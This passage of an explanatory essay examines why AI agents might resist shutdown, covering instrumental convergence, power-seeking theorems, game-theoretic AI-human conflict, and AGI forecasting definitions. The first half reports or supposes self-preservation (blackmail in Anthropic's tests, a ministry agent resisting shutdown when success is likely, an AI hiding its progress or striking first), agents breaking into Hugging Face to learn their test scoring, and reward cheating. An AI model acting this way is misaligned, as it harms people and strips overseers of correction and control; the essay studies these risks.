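Bostrom developed the idea in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, a thesis he called instrumental convergence. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. A machine with the goal of calculating digits of pi and one with the goal of curing malaria could both use more computers, and both will usually achieve less if someone shuts them down.

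The health ministry's agent from earlier gives a more realistic example. Suppose that it would prevent 100 more deaths if it stayed on, but the ministry plans to turn it off. The agent could try to stop this. If it fails, officials will lose confidence in the whole programme and cancel a vaccine that would have prevented 50 deaths. With a probability q of success, resisting changes the expected number of deaths prevented by

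$$100q - 50(1-q)$$

This is positive only when q is greater than one third. An agent with a 10% chance of success should accept the shutdown, because resisting would lose 35 lives on average. With a 50% chance, resisting would save 25 lives on average. The agent has the same goal in both cases and never classifies the officials as enemies.

So good behaviour by a weak agent may not show how a stronger one with the same goal would behave. The example also suggests that developers can reduce the risk by making resistance less likely to succeed, giving the agent a goal that staying on doesn't help it achieve, or limiting the goal to a task that ends before anyone wants to turn it off.

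### One shutdown and three other outcomes

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A small example shows the main idea. An agent first chooses whether to accept shutdown. If it accepts, only one outcome is possible. If it avoids shutdown, it can choose among three others, A, B and C.

We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw the value it gives each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. No outcome has an advantage, so each is the agent's favourite with probability 1/4. It avoids shutdown whenever its favourite is A, B or C:

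$$P(\text{avoid shutdown}) = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

If avoiding shutdown leaves n outcomes available, the probability that the agent avoids it is n/(n+1), which rises to 10/11 when n is 10. The shape of the distribution of values doesn't matter. We can also get the result without probabilities by counting the 24 ways to assign four different values, such as 10, 7, 3 and 1, to shutdown and three other outcomes. Shutdown receives the 10 in six of these, and the agent avoids it in the other 18.

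Turner and colleagues extend this counting argument to much larger decision problems. They show that when one choice keeps more options open, in a precise sense, most ways of assigning rewards make that choice optimal, at least if the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. Their proof doesn't assume that the agent is conscious or hostile, or that there are people in its environment.

One objection is that training doesn't draw goals at random. Developers choose what to reward, and they can reward an agent for accepting shutdown. Suppose that the values of A, B and C are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, but training has widened the range for shutdown to between 0 and 2. Half the time, shutdown is worth more than 1, so the agent always chooses it. The other half of the time, shutdown has its original one-in-four chance of being chosen. Overall, the agent now accepts shutdown 62.5% of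 the time, up from 25%.

Training can also make an agent more likely to avoid shutdown. If an agent earns points for completing tasks and nothing while it is off, then shutdown is worth 0 and every other outcome is worth more, so the agent always avoids shutdown. The objection shows that three in four is not an estimate for real systems, but it doesn't show that the right figure is lower.

The theorem is also limited to optimal agents, and trained systems are rarely optimal, as Turner and colleagues point out. Turner has since argued that we shouldn't assume a system trained on a reward will pursue that reward. For example, one agent learned to run to the end of a level when its developers were rewarding it for getting a coin.

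### Gallow's critique

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts the random draw for the sake of argument and asks which choices an agent would tend to make if we knew nothing about its desires. He finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving the agent's current desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He doesn't find a general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. He concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence is likely to cause a catastrophe.

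This is compatible with the example of A, B and C, where the agent tends to avoid shutdown because we assumed that staying on gives it more choices. In other cases, survival may leave an agent with only one thing to do, and gaining one resource may require it to give up other opportunities. Which choice keeps more options open depends on the situation.

The example also assumes that shutdown is a single outcome. An agent that cares about the world may also care what people do after they turn it off. If they will choose A, B or C at random, accepting shutdown gives the agent the average of the three values, while staying on lets it pick the highest, so staying on is always at least as good. But if people would have chosen the agent's favourite anyway, it gains nothing by resisting. The agent's incentive to resist therefore depends largely on whether it and the people want the same things,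 which we can't learn from random draws.

A bias can also be real without making the result likely. If an agent has 1,000 plans to choose from, a bias that doubles the chance of one plan may raise it from 0.1% to 0.2%. An agent could also avoid shutdown without killing anyone. It might negotiate or move to another computer, and for many goals violence would be a wasteful way to stay on.

A defender of Bostrom could reply that small risks add up because a long-lived agent makes many decisions. If each of 100 decisions carried an independent 2% chance of serious conflict, the chance of at least one serious conflict would be about 87%. But a single agent's decisions aren't independent, because it doesn't get a new goal each time. An agent that accepts correction today will probably accept it tomorrow, unless its circumstances change a lot.

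Gallow's critique is therefore strong against the claim that nearly any goal leads to catastrophe by default, but weaker against the more modest claim that a capable agent with an open-ended goal can have a reason to resist people. The ministry's agent had such a reason without our assuming that its goal was drawn at random.

### When each side has reason to fear the other

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, offer a theory closer to the films. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they consider AI systems that can act on their own and whose goals conflict with those of people. People can turn such a system off or retrain it, and the law does not protect it. The system may be able to disempower people. Each side has to decide whether to attack the other or leave it alone.

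The following invented payoffs show the problem. The first number in each cell is for people and the second is for the AI.

| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI holds back, people get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, people get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. People therefore do better by attacking whatever the AI does, and the same reasoning applies to the AI. Both attack and get 1 each, although both would have preferred peace. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

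In this situation, a machine and people could each correctly judge the other to be a threat. Their judgments come from the position they are in, so neither side has to be evil. This makes Skynet's response to its operators' panic in the sequel look less arbitrary.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems basic legal rights, including the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. The two sides could then trade, which would make peace more valuable. Suppose trade raises the payoff for mutual peace from 3 to 5. Holding back is now the better choice for each side if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If it thinks the chance is lower, attacking is still better.

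Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2024) looks more closely at why the two sides might fail to reach a deal, using a bargaining model that political scientists developed to explain wars between states. Suppose that people and an AI are competing over resources worth 100, a war would reduce each side's payoff by 10, and the AI would win with probability 0.3. Fighting is worth 20 to the AI (30 minus 10) and 60 to people (70 minus 10). Any deal that gives the AI between 20 and 40 is therefore better than war for both sides.

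Now suppose that the AI is improving, and everyone expects its chance of winning to be 0.8 next year. It can then demand at least 70, which leaves people with at most 30. They would rather fight now and get 60. The AI could promise to keep accepting 40, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it's stronger. So people have a reason to attack early, and if the AI expects this, it has a reason to hide how fast it's improving or to strike first. Uncertainty makes matters worse, because the two sides may disagree about who would win.

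This theory applies only to an AI with lasting goals, since the bail model and a pure tool AI have nothing to bargain for. It also works best when the two sides have roughly comparable power, because legal rights offer little protection against a party that can ignore the courts. If 100 units are at stake, and the AI has a 0.99 chance of winning them all but would lose 1 unit by fighting, it will refuse any deal that gives it less than 98. A peaceful settlement is still possible, but it leaves people with at most 2.

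### Tests and an incident

In 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of tests that put language models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In the best-known test, the emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Some also did harmful things when nobody threatened to replace them but the company's plans conflicted with their assigned goal. Telling them not to behave this way helped but didn't always stop them.

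Instrumental convergence would lead us to expect this from an agent with a goal and an obstacle, and in some runs the models' written reasoning described the problem in roughly those terms. But the researchers designed the situations to leave few good alternatives, and placed the embarrassing secret where the model would find it. The tests show that models could behave like this, but not how often they would do so at work. They also don't show whether the models cared about being replaced or were continuing a story that seemed to be heading towards blackmail.

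In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. The attack is harder to dismiss as an artificial scenario because it hit a real company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that they seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test scored them.

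The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to learn about their score, much as o1 used a badly configured interface to reach a secret string. Nothing in that finding resembles Skynet's judgment that humanity is a threat. The agents' conduct fits the agent model quite well, but nobody was about to shut them down, so it is better evidence that agents ignore boundaries than that they protect themselves. Investigators also have to infer motives from what agents write and do, and what an agent writes may not accurately describe what caused its behaviour.

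The two cases suggest that developers should worry about ordinary goals with weak limits. The agents were pursuing a test score, which is an ordinary goal, and they still harmed an outside company.

### Learning the role from stories

A third way a machine could turn against people is by learning from stories like these films. Language models are trained on huge amounts of text, including many stories in which an AI rebels. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggests that such stories could shape a model's expectations about its own behaviour and cause it to rebel as well. He also worries that a model could take moral ideas to an extreme, deciding, for example, that exterminating humanity is justified because people eat animals or have driven some species to extinction.

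That second possibility is close to Ultron's reasoning. Amodei doesn't present either as inevitable, and he is sceptical of arguments that training will almost certainly lead a model to pursue power. He argues that a model may pick up strange motives from its training in many ways, and that a simple theory of goals won't predict all of them.

If a language model simulates characters, as janus argued, then developers choose one for it when they tell it that it is an AI. If most of the powerful AIs in its training text lie to their makers when someone tries to turn them off, lying is a likely continuation when someone tries to turn the model off. The model can lie without wanting to survive, but if it controls an email account and threatens someone, the lack of that desire won't make much difference to them.

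Experiments support parts of this account. In *Taken out of Context* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one that always answers in German. When the researchers later asked a model to act as that chatbot, it could answer in German, even though it had seen no examples of the behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models trained on documents about AI systems cheating to get higher rewards became more likely to cheat themselves, although the documents didn't show them how.

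*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Cameron Tice and colleagues, is a more direct test. They trained language models with about 7 billion weights from scratch, and varied how much of the text described AI systems behaving badly or well. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in test questions, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of such choices from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models helpful and safe reduced these differences but didn't remove them.

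These results make it plausible that stories influence how models behave, but they don't show that a film could cause a disaster. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers mostly measured answers to questions about imaginary situations. They also added large numbers of documents written for the experiment, whereas novels and film scripts are a small part of ordinary training text and include many friendly robots. Developers can respond at fairly low cost by adding better examples and training a stable character, without stopping anyone from writing about hostile machines.

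A system can learn to imitate the role of a machine that judges humanity a threat only if it learns from text about AI. The bail model was trained only on court records, so it has no such role to imitate. The text used to train language models contains many examples of the role, and people are now giving these models tools that would let them act it out.

| | Story | Narrow system | Agent model |
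|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of the conflict** | The machine judges people to be dangerous or harmful and decides to remove them | People act on a wrong output, or use a correct one for a bad purpose | People obstruct the agent's goal, hold resources it needs, or give it reason to fear an attack |
| **Abilities needed** | A broad model of the world, moral or strategic judgement, a wish to act on it, planning, control of weapons | Skill at one task, with people or a simple program supplying the action | A goal outside a single task, knowledge of what could obstruct it, planning, some way to overcome the obstacle |
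| **Remedy** | In the films, destroying the machine or changing its mind; in training, better examples of how an AI behaves | Human review, independent checks, limits on what may follow from an output | Limited goals, acceptance of shutdown, restricted access, and perhaps agreements that make peace worth keeping |

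## How the definition changes a forecast

Forecasters' median dates for human-level or superhuman AI run from 2027 to the next century. Part of that spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI is improving, and part comes from forecasters answering different questions. Even some existing systems count as superintelligent under some of the three definitions but not others.

| System | Superhuman in one domain | Superhuman in virtually all domains | The same, plus pursuing goals on its own |
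|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes | No | No |
| AlphaFold | Yes | No | No |
| Strongest general models | Yes, at some tasks | No, with clear weaknesses in judgement | No, although they can run as agents |
| OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model | Probably, at finding proofs | Not shown | Not shown |

The first two rows are easy, because each system is far ahead of people at its own task and can't do anything else.

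The third row covers several models because no single one leads every test. The first cell is a yes because even old language models predict the next word better than people can. The second is a no because of results like those METR published in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A machine that is superhuman in virtually all domains has to beat the people who can design a useful AI test, even though most people would fail at it too. METR doesn't think progress has stopped, and its account of the work is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and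 colleagues, 2026).

General models can also do much worse than a specialist model. Partly (2026), a company that sells AI for car repair, tested models on identifying a car's exact variant. Its own narrow model was right for 19 cars out of 20, while the best general model, Claude Fable 5.2, was right for 4. Human experts got 18 of 250 wrong on their first pick. Partly was testing its own product, however, and some of the gap may come from a difference in information. Its model draws on licensed manufacturers' data, while the general models had only the vehicle's identification number and the open web. The specialist's lead was much smaller on finding the correct part, at 75% against 63% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

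OpenAI's mathematics model gets a "probably" because of the proofs it found in 2026. Outsiders can't test it on other work, so the last two cells in its row are "not shown" rather than "no".

No system in the table passes the second test, so none can pass the third. We can't tell from today's evidence how much later the third date would be.

### Two scores for one model

Even a single benchmark can support two answers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the aim. A model plays through a harness, the software that sends it the state of the game and relays its moves back to the game.

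OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that, with the second harness, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

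OpenAI's July post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much the harness matters. It describes changing two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had solved an open problem in mathematics but did poorly on these games. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed old material when it ran long. With both enabled, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

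By December, Faisal (2026) had reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, again with a provider adapter. He also reported that Tufa Labs won the competition for open-source systems that run offline, scoring 72.56%.

The provider's harness is better for measuring a model's best performance, since we wouldn't take away a person's memory between moves. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies. But a forecaster who had bet that GPT-6 Astra would pass 90% at launch would have won with one harness and lost with the other. ARC Prize adds that even a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence, because the games are closed worlds in which the same move always has the same effect.

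### A week's work or a year's

METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. A model has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take people an hour. Its 80% horizon is shorter. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey.

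Suppose one forecaster defines the milestone as 80% success at tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, and another uses tasks that take a 2,000-hour working year. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling about every four months. Extending the Mythos figure at that rate, and at half that rate, gives these dates.

| Time to double | 40-hour tasks | 2,000-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
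| Eight months | Late 2028 | Mid-2032 |

The stricter definition adds just under two years to a forecast if progress is fast and just under four if it is slow. The slower a forecaster expects progress to be, the more years the definition adds, so we can't adjust for it by subtracting a fixed number.

The table illustrates the arithmetic and is not a prediction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time is close to a straight line. This gives some support to extrapolation,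 but only over task lengths that someone has tested.

AI may also progress more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that research jobs are much messier than benchmark tasks. He says OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extending METR's chart would predict. His evidence includes little from Anthropic, where METR found that models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that human researchers there remained in control and used AI mostly as an assistant. Naam's and METR's findings can both be true, because METR's figure comes from benchmark scores and Naam's from jobs.

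### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines the forecasts of its users. In late October 2026, its median date for the first "weakly general" AI was 3 September 2027, and its median for the first "general" AI was 8 November 2030.

An early version of the weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires one system to pass four tests.

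- It passes a Turing test, in which judges chat with people and machines and try to tell them apart, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
- It scores at least 90% on a set of sentences whose pronouns make sense only to a reader with everyday knowledge.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam.
- It explores all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

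The system must also be able to explain its work, so developers can't simply bundle four specialized systems together. But the criteria require only a little generality and no autonomy outside a video game, so a machine could meet them all and still be unable to do any paid job.

The question about general AI is harder. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of the criteria, which include a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, an average of 90% on a broad set of exam questions, and the robotic skill to assemble a detailed model Ferrari from instructions. The remaining criterion is a programming test. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes these criteria as both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind, so a system could do most remote work before it could build the car. But the criteria don't require long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system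 could meet them and still be no use in a laboratory.

Metaculus also has a question about superintelligence, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021). Forecasters estimate the time between the first weakly general AI and a system that can match the best people of 2021 at any task, either itself or by designing other machines. The example tasks range from Nobel-level science to professional sport. The median forecast in October 2026 was 28.1 months.

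Adding 28.1 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Together, these forecasts imply that a machine that could build a champion footballer will arrive before one that can assemble a model car. Adding medians is a rough method, and 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. But a commenter in the forum discussion *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* called an earlier set of these medians inconsistent, when weakly general and general AI were 11 years apart. The simplest explanation is that many forecasters respond to a question's title rather than its criteria.

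A separate Metaculus question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), covers a superintelligent oracle, which would only have to answer questions. The median forecast was 21.2 months at the end of October 2025, the latest available. Earlier that month, forecasters expected the oracle to take 22.4 months and superintelligence 32.6, about ten months longer. Much of that difference could be due to the physical work rather than autonomy. In October 2024, forecasters on Haifisch's question, *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence*, gave the oracle a 77% chance of coming first.

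### Two surveys and a scenario

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel uses a much more demanding definition of artificial general intelligence. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. This definition requires great breadth, but it doesn't specify whether a person may set up or check the work.

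In April and May 2026, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 2047. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore only 40%. If the probability rises evenly between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, it passes 50% in about 2057, so quoting 2050 without the condition makes the experts sound about seven years more optimistic than they are.

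Katja Grace's group AI Impacts asks AI researchers when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In autumn 2023, the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, as Grace and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). "Unaided" requires autonomy in one sense, since nobody may help the machines. But "machines" is plural, so a large collection of narrow systems, much like Drexler's services, would count if together they could do every task, even if no single system were general.

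*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has four milestones. The first is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do. The second does the same for all AI research, the third is vastly better than the best AI researcher, and the fourth, artificial superintelligence, is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The scenario puts the first in March 2027 and the fourth in December 2027. Its authors found these dates plausible but did not present them as medians, and they have revised their forecasts more than once since.

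| Milestone | Date (when forecast) | Requires generality? | Requires autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | September 2027 (October 2026) | Slightly | No |
| Metaculus, general AI | November 2030 (October 2026) | Partly | Only to assemble the model |
| Metaculus, superintelligent oracle | 21.2 months after weakly general AI (October 2025) | Implied by the name | No |
| Metaculus, superintelligence | 28.1 months after weakly general AI (October 2026) | Yes, including physical work | Not stated, though some tasks need it |
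| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, AGI | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters (spring 2026) | Yes, for non-physical work | Not stated |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | 2047 (autumn 2023) | Every task, but not in one system | Yes, in that nobody may help |
| AI Futures Project, superintelligence | December 2027, in a scenario (April 2025) | Yes, for cognitive work | Not in the definition |

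### Wording or progress?

The best evidence about the effect of wording comes from the AI Impacts survey. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. The two dates should be nearly the same, because occupations are made of tasks and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The questions were assigned at random, so the two groups can't have differed much in their views of AI.

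Wording doesn't always explain most of the disagreement between forecasts. When the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks of eight hours or more, the median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. All three groups answered the same question, so the nine-year spread reflects differences in what they expected or knew about progress.

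Forecasts also change when the wording of the question stays the same. In March 2026, Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of general AI was September 2032. By October, it was November 2030, nearly two years earlier. News about AI is the obvious explanation, though the mix of forecasters may also have changed.

Metaculus's forecast of 2030 is 20 years earlier than the experts' 2050. Neither forecast's definition includes the other's, since one requires a robot and the other requires competence at every desk job. The forecasters also differ, and 80,000 Hours says Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI. It also describes a 2022 survey in which 33 superforecasters used Metaculus's definition and gave a median chance of 25% by 2048. The survey predates ChatGPT, but a stricter definition can't explain their caution. So some of the 20-year gap probably comes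 from who is answering, and nobody can say how much until someone asks the same people about both definitions at the same time.

The panel's experts may be underestimating how fast AI is improving, at least on benchmarks. Their median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and Mythos had nearly reached that by May. This is weaker evidence about when AI will match professionals in every occupation.

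People who expect superintelligence soon often treat its definition as a detail. In *AI 2027*, a machine that is better than people at everything arrives only nine months after one that is excellent at coding, because automated research quickly supplies the missing abilities. Someone who thinks judgement, robotics and slow experiments will delay progress could put decades between the two. METR's November results give some support to the slower forecast, since choosing what to research takes judgement, and models did poorly at the tasks that needed it. But METR ran those tests on public models, and it had found that Anthropic's fastest gains came with unreleased ones.

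### Writing a question that could resolve

Anyone who wants a usable forecast has to settle these matters before people start predicting.

1. **The tasks.** List the fields, say how testers will pick tasks from them, and keep the tasks secret until the test. "Virtually all" needs a number, such as 95 fields out of 100. Include work that no program can mark, or the list will favour what machines already do well.
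2. **The people.** Say whether the machine has to beat an average professional, the best individual or a large team. The panel's main text uses the 90th percentile, while a footnote to the same article refers to "top human performance", which is much harder to beat. Fix the year of the people's tools as well, as Genewein and colleagues do with 2010.
3. **Reliability.** A system that succeeds at 80% of tasks will get through ten in a row only about 11% of the time, if its failures are independent. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 tasks without a failure. Say too whether opponents may look for weaknesses, as they did with KataGo.
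4. **The help.** Specify the harness, data, number of attempts, number of copies and cost. GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ by 37 points because of the harness alone.
5. **Unaided action.** If answers are enough, the question is about an oracle. If the system must act, say who sets its goal, how long it works without instructions, and what counts as a person stepping in.
6. **The judge.** Metaculus's early wording accepts a credible statement by a system's developers that it meets the criteria. An independent tester would be safer, because developers have a product to sell.

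A question that followed this list might read:

> By 31 December 2035, will one AI system do better than teams of five leading professionals in at least 95 of 100 listed fields? Independent testers will set 20 secret tasks in each field, and the system must win at least 18 of them. Both sides may use any software on sale in 2026. For each task, the system gets one attempt and up to 30 days, can cost no more than the team, and receives no human input after the opening instructions. Judges will not know which side produced the work.

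This is a question about a general agent. If a person could approve each step, a tool could pass as well.
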